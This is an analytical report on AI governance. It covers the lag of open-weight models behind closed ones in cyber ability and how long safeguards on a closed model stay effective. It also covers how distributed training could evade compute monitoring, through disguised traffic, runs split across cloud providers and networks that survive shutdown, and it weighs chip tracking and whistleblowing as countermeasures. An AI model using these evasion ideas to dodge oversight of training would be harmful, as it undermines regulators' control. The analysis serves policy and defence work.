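Open models are further behind at hacking. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best of them. AISI tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, on 70 short security tasks and found it about as good as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a stalled attack doesn't show whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

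| Comparison | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, best open model, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, general ability, best American open model, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, general ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months |

These figures come from different tests, so comparing them does not show a trend. However, AISI's own earlier measurements do suggest a trend, since they showed a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

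### How long a restriction lasts

Suppose a company releases a model in January that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, with filters that block criminal uses. If open models lag four to seven months behind, one with similar skill will appear between May and August, and a careful hacker will no longer need the company's model.

The hacker needs a computer that can run the open model. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, they take up 550 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of seven H100 chips. A server with eight of these chips cost about $250,000 in 2025, though many companies rent them out by the hour. Smaller models take longer to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the most capable models of the day within a year. The block in this example would therefore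 last about half a year against someone with a server and perhaps a year against someone with a good home computer.

Many people who use large open models send their requests to a hosting company, which could check the requests for misuse as OpenAI and Anthropic do. But several hosts can offer the same model, and a user who wants privacy will choose a host that doesn't check.

Price also holds some people back, but not for long. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year. The rate is about 75-fold a year when a level of ability is new and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

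In another test, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 write working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000. If that price fell 13-fold a year, it would be $77 after one year and $6 after two. At the faster initial rate, it would be $13 after one year. These are rough guesses, because Roodman and Bye measured prices for mathematics, science and games, and a real attack has costs besides the model. Still, a drop to $13 would make these attacks affordable for many amateurs whom a $1,000 price would put off.

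A temporary restriction can still be useful. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers have equally good ones without safeguards. Six months is long enough to fix many flaws in a browser, but probably too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. The company's filters also keep catching careless people who still use the mainstream chatbot after an open alternative exists.

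Governments could lengthen the lag by persuading developers to stop publishing their best models, though nobody could recall the models already in circulation. Only a few companies would have to agree, but the leading ones are Chinese, and an American rule would not bind them. If the Chinese companies stopped and the American ones did not, the lag by Raschka's measure would be about six months instead of three.

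In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) expect that if the usual publishers of open models stopped releasing them, training by groups that pool their computers would matter much more, because it would give people another way to get a model that no company controls.

### Why training normally needs one site

Developers usually spread training over many chips by giving each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of the data. After each batch, every group works out how much to change each parameter. The groups then average their changes so that the copies stay identical. Each exchange contains as many numbers as the model has parameters, and training takes hundreds of thousands of exchanges. Inside a data centre, special cables carry this traffic.

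Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen over home internet connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits a second. The example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, processed in batches of 63 million tokens. If each number takes 32 bits and each site has to send one full set and receive another, the sums are:

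- Data per exchange: 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ≈ 43 trillion bits
- Time per exchange: 43 trillion / 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days
- Number of exchanges: 14.8 trillion / 63 million ≈ 235,000
- Total: 235,000 × 8.3 days ≈ 1.95 million days, or about 5,300 years

Epoch AI rounds this to 5,000 years. It covers only the transfers, with no time for calculation.

DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each site trains its own copy of the model alone for many batches and records the total change. The sites then exchange these totals, average them, update the shared model and start again. In the original experiments, sites could work alone for up to 500 batches with a small loss of quality. Exchanging once every 500 batches would reduce the 5,300 years to less than 11.

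Sites can also send less each time. Rounding each number from 32 bits to 4 would cut the 11 years to about 16 months. Some methods send only the largest changes, and each site saves the rest to add to a later exchange. Epoch AI thinks combining such methods could make far larger runs over the internet technically possible, but developers have not tested every combination at scale.

The model also learns somewhat less from the same amount of computation. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the computation by a third. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

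### Two runs from 2026

Kryś and colleagues distinguish between a company that trains one model across its own data centres and a community that pools its members' computers without a central coordinator, which they call "decentralised". A large training run of each kind appeared in 2026.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest pooled run to date, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and up to 20 contributors took part at a time. Each had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are together roughly as powerful as 18 H100s. The contributors alternated between 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so their chips were idle only 5.5 percent of the time.

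Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained conventionally on nearly twice as much data. It scored 67.1 percent on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Llama 2, but did slightly worse on some other tests. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so the best pooled model was almost three years behind, while the best downloadable one is about three months behind. At present, pooled training adds little to the risk that open-weight models already create.

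Google DeepMind's run belongs to the first kind. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can supply. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method cut the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84. In tests on real models, average accuracy was 64.1 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training.

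This weakens the case for trying to prevent large training runs by slowing the links between groups of chips. Inspectors would have to make the limit more than 200 times stricter to stop a run like the simulated one, and that might also make a busy chatbot unusable. Ansari cites a warning that the value of such limits is "increasingly questionable".

### What an observer on the network would see

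The contributors to Covenant-72B uploaded their updates to ordinary cloud storage run by the internet company Cloudflare, and everyone downloaded them from there instead of exchanging them directly. An internet provider would have seen encrypted files going to and from a host that a vast number of other customers also use.

Each contributor compressed its files by sending only one number in 64, at 14 bits each. For 72 billion parameters, that comes to about 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. With 20 contributors, each would upload 2 gigabytes and download about 37 gigabytes every 21 minutes. The paper gives an upload limit of 110 megabits a second, but at that speed the upload alone would take 143 seconds, twice the reported time for the whole exchange. The correct unit is probably megabytes a second, in which case contributors needed a fast business connection rather than a home one.

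A company backing up its files or a studio sharing film footage can produce traffic similar to that of training over the internet. Unlike a chatbot's streamed answer, a training update is sent as a large file, and an observer can infer at most the model's rough size from the size of the file. The regular timing of the updates is a better clue, but backups also run on schedules, and Kryś and colleagues think operators could probably disguise the pattern.

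Suppose that a million business connections in a country regularly move large files to and from cloud storage, and 20 of them belong to a forbidden training run. A detector that caught all 20 and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 2 percent of the flagged connections would belong to the run. That is too few to justify accusing anybody, but the list would be short enough to check against electricity records, since each site in the run would also draw a steady load day and night. The weakest part of this estimate is the 0.1 percent rate, which is assumed. The sites could also be in 20 different countries, each with only a few suspicious connections, and no single government would link them.

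Investigators could have found Covenant-72B without surveillance. Its organisers coordinated the work on a public blockchain, and an investigator with the right hardware could have joined. The organisers of a secret run would have to select its members, which would exclude most of the people whose computers they need.

### Will pooled training catch up?

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled training runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest models of the time used. Covenant-72B falls within that range, at about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

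Pooled runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and closing it would take

ln(1,000) / ln(20/5) ≈ 5.0 years

Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which would fit a gap of about 2,000. The difference matters a little because five years from December 2025 is the end of 2030, so on growth rates alone, Epoch AI's conclusion that pooled training won't catch up this decade would be a close call.

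Other reasonable assumptions lead to a later date. Epoch AI says pooled training runs have grown 600,000-fold since 2020, which over five full years is 14-fold a year rather than 20-fold. Pooled runs would also have to make up for the efficiency they lose by using many sites.

| Assumption | Years to catch up |
|---|---|
| Growth of 20-fold a year against 5 | 5.0 |
| The same, but pooled runs need six times the computation | 6.3 |
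| Growth of 14-fold a year against 5 | 6.6 |

A shortage of computers would probably slow pooled training well before then. Precedents examined by Epoch AI, including Bitcoin mining and Folding@home, whose volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, suggest that pooled runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their present size. Epoch AI thinks this leaves room for three to six more years of growth at the current pace. But at 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take only 2.8 years. By then, frontier runs would have grown almost 100-fold and would still be about 20 times the size of pooled runs.

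A ban would change the comparison because it would stop the frontier from moving. Pooled runs that kept growing 20-fold a year would reach a frozen frontier in 2.3 years and a low fixed limit much sooner. Training Covenant-72B already took almost half of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. A ban that also restricted the supply of chips would slow pooled runs too, but the size of the effect would depend on how many chips were already privately owned.

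### What changes for governments

Kryś and colleagues worry that a developer could evade rules that apply above a certain amount of computation by dividing one run among several cloud companies, so that no single company sees enough to report it. They call this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to stay under a reporting threshold. Cloud companies might detect it by comparing which addresses their customers' machines communicate with and how much data they exchange, but they would have to share customer information with their competitors.

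Shutting down a run would also become harder. Google's system kept training after whole sites dropped out, and added them back when they recovered. Google designed it this way to cope with hardware failures, but the design also means that police would not stop a run by closing one site. In a network with no central coordinator, there might be nobody to serve with an order. Kryś and colleagues reported that no training network had yet become fully decentralised, although some developers were aiming for it.

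The later stages of training are especially easy to spread out. A model that is learning to reason produces many trial answers, and a program scores them to guide changes to the model. Producing the answers takes most of the computation and needs little communication. In a 2025 run called INTELLECT-2, the machines that produced the answers used four times as much computing power as those that updated the model. Sensors that distinguish training from answering questions might therefore misclassify most of the machines in such a run as an ordinary chatbot service.

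Some people welcome these changes. Kryś and colleagues note that pooled training could use private data without its owners handing it over, and could keep a few companies from gaining too much power. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a similar point about power in *Import AI 439*. He counts about five companies that can now train a frontier model, and describes pooled training as a way for universities and other groups to combine their resources. A government that suppressed pooled training would also hold back these groups.

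### Chips, people and large sites

The case that monitoring can keep up depends very little on reading network traffic. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes traffic monitoring as probably ineffective against distributed training, and rates chip tracking, whistleblowing and inspections among the most effective measures.

Distributed training changes where the chips are, but a developer needs at least as many of them as for training in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines for printing the finest circuits. Governments could track each new chip from the factory to a registered site. This would work about as well for a limit of 100 chips as for one of 100,000, but it would not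 locate chips already sold.

Outsiders can already follow much of the trade in AI chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes ordinary trade statistics suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. That would buy nearly 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices, enough for about 6,000 clusters of 16. Researchers apparently found this evidence only after the chips had gone.

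A large secret run also depends on many people keeping quiet. If each of *n* participants has an independent chance *q* of informing the authorities, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. At least 70 contributors took part in Covenant-72B over the whole run. If *q* is 1 percent, the chance that at least one of 70 participants informs is 51 percent, and with 1,000 participants a report is almost certain. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward, because states would sign such a treaty only if fear of AI were already widespread. The formula overstates the chance of a report from a group of committed believers, or from a state project whose staff could go to prison for talking.

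The most capable models will probably still need large sites for some years. In late 2025 the largest data centres had the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, and their owners had no reason to accept the losses of training over the internet. Kryś and colleagues add that if a pooled project invents a better method, the large companies can adopt it too.

Ordinary graphics chips are harder to account for. Millions of people own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, had about 280,000 of these chips at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that a network with the same total computing power could do a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is 20 times MIRI's limit. But training a large model this way is harder than simulating proteins, because protein simulations divide into separate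 pieces that need little communication, and a home computer lacks the memory to hold a large model. The company Pluralis Research splits a model among volunteers' machines, and had trained one with 7.5 billion parameters by the end of 2025.

Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps growing, governments could within a decade be unable to detect the largest runs by their physical traces. New chip features might replace those traces, but they could take most of that decade to arrive, so work on them would have to begin soon.
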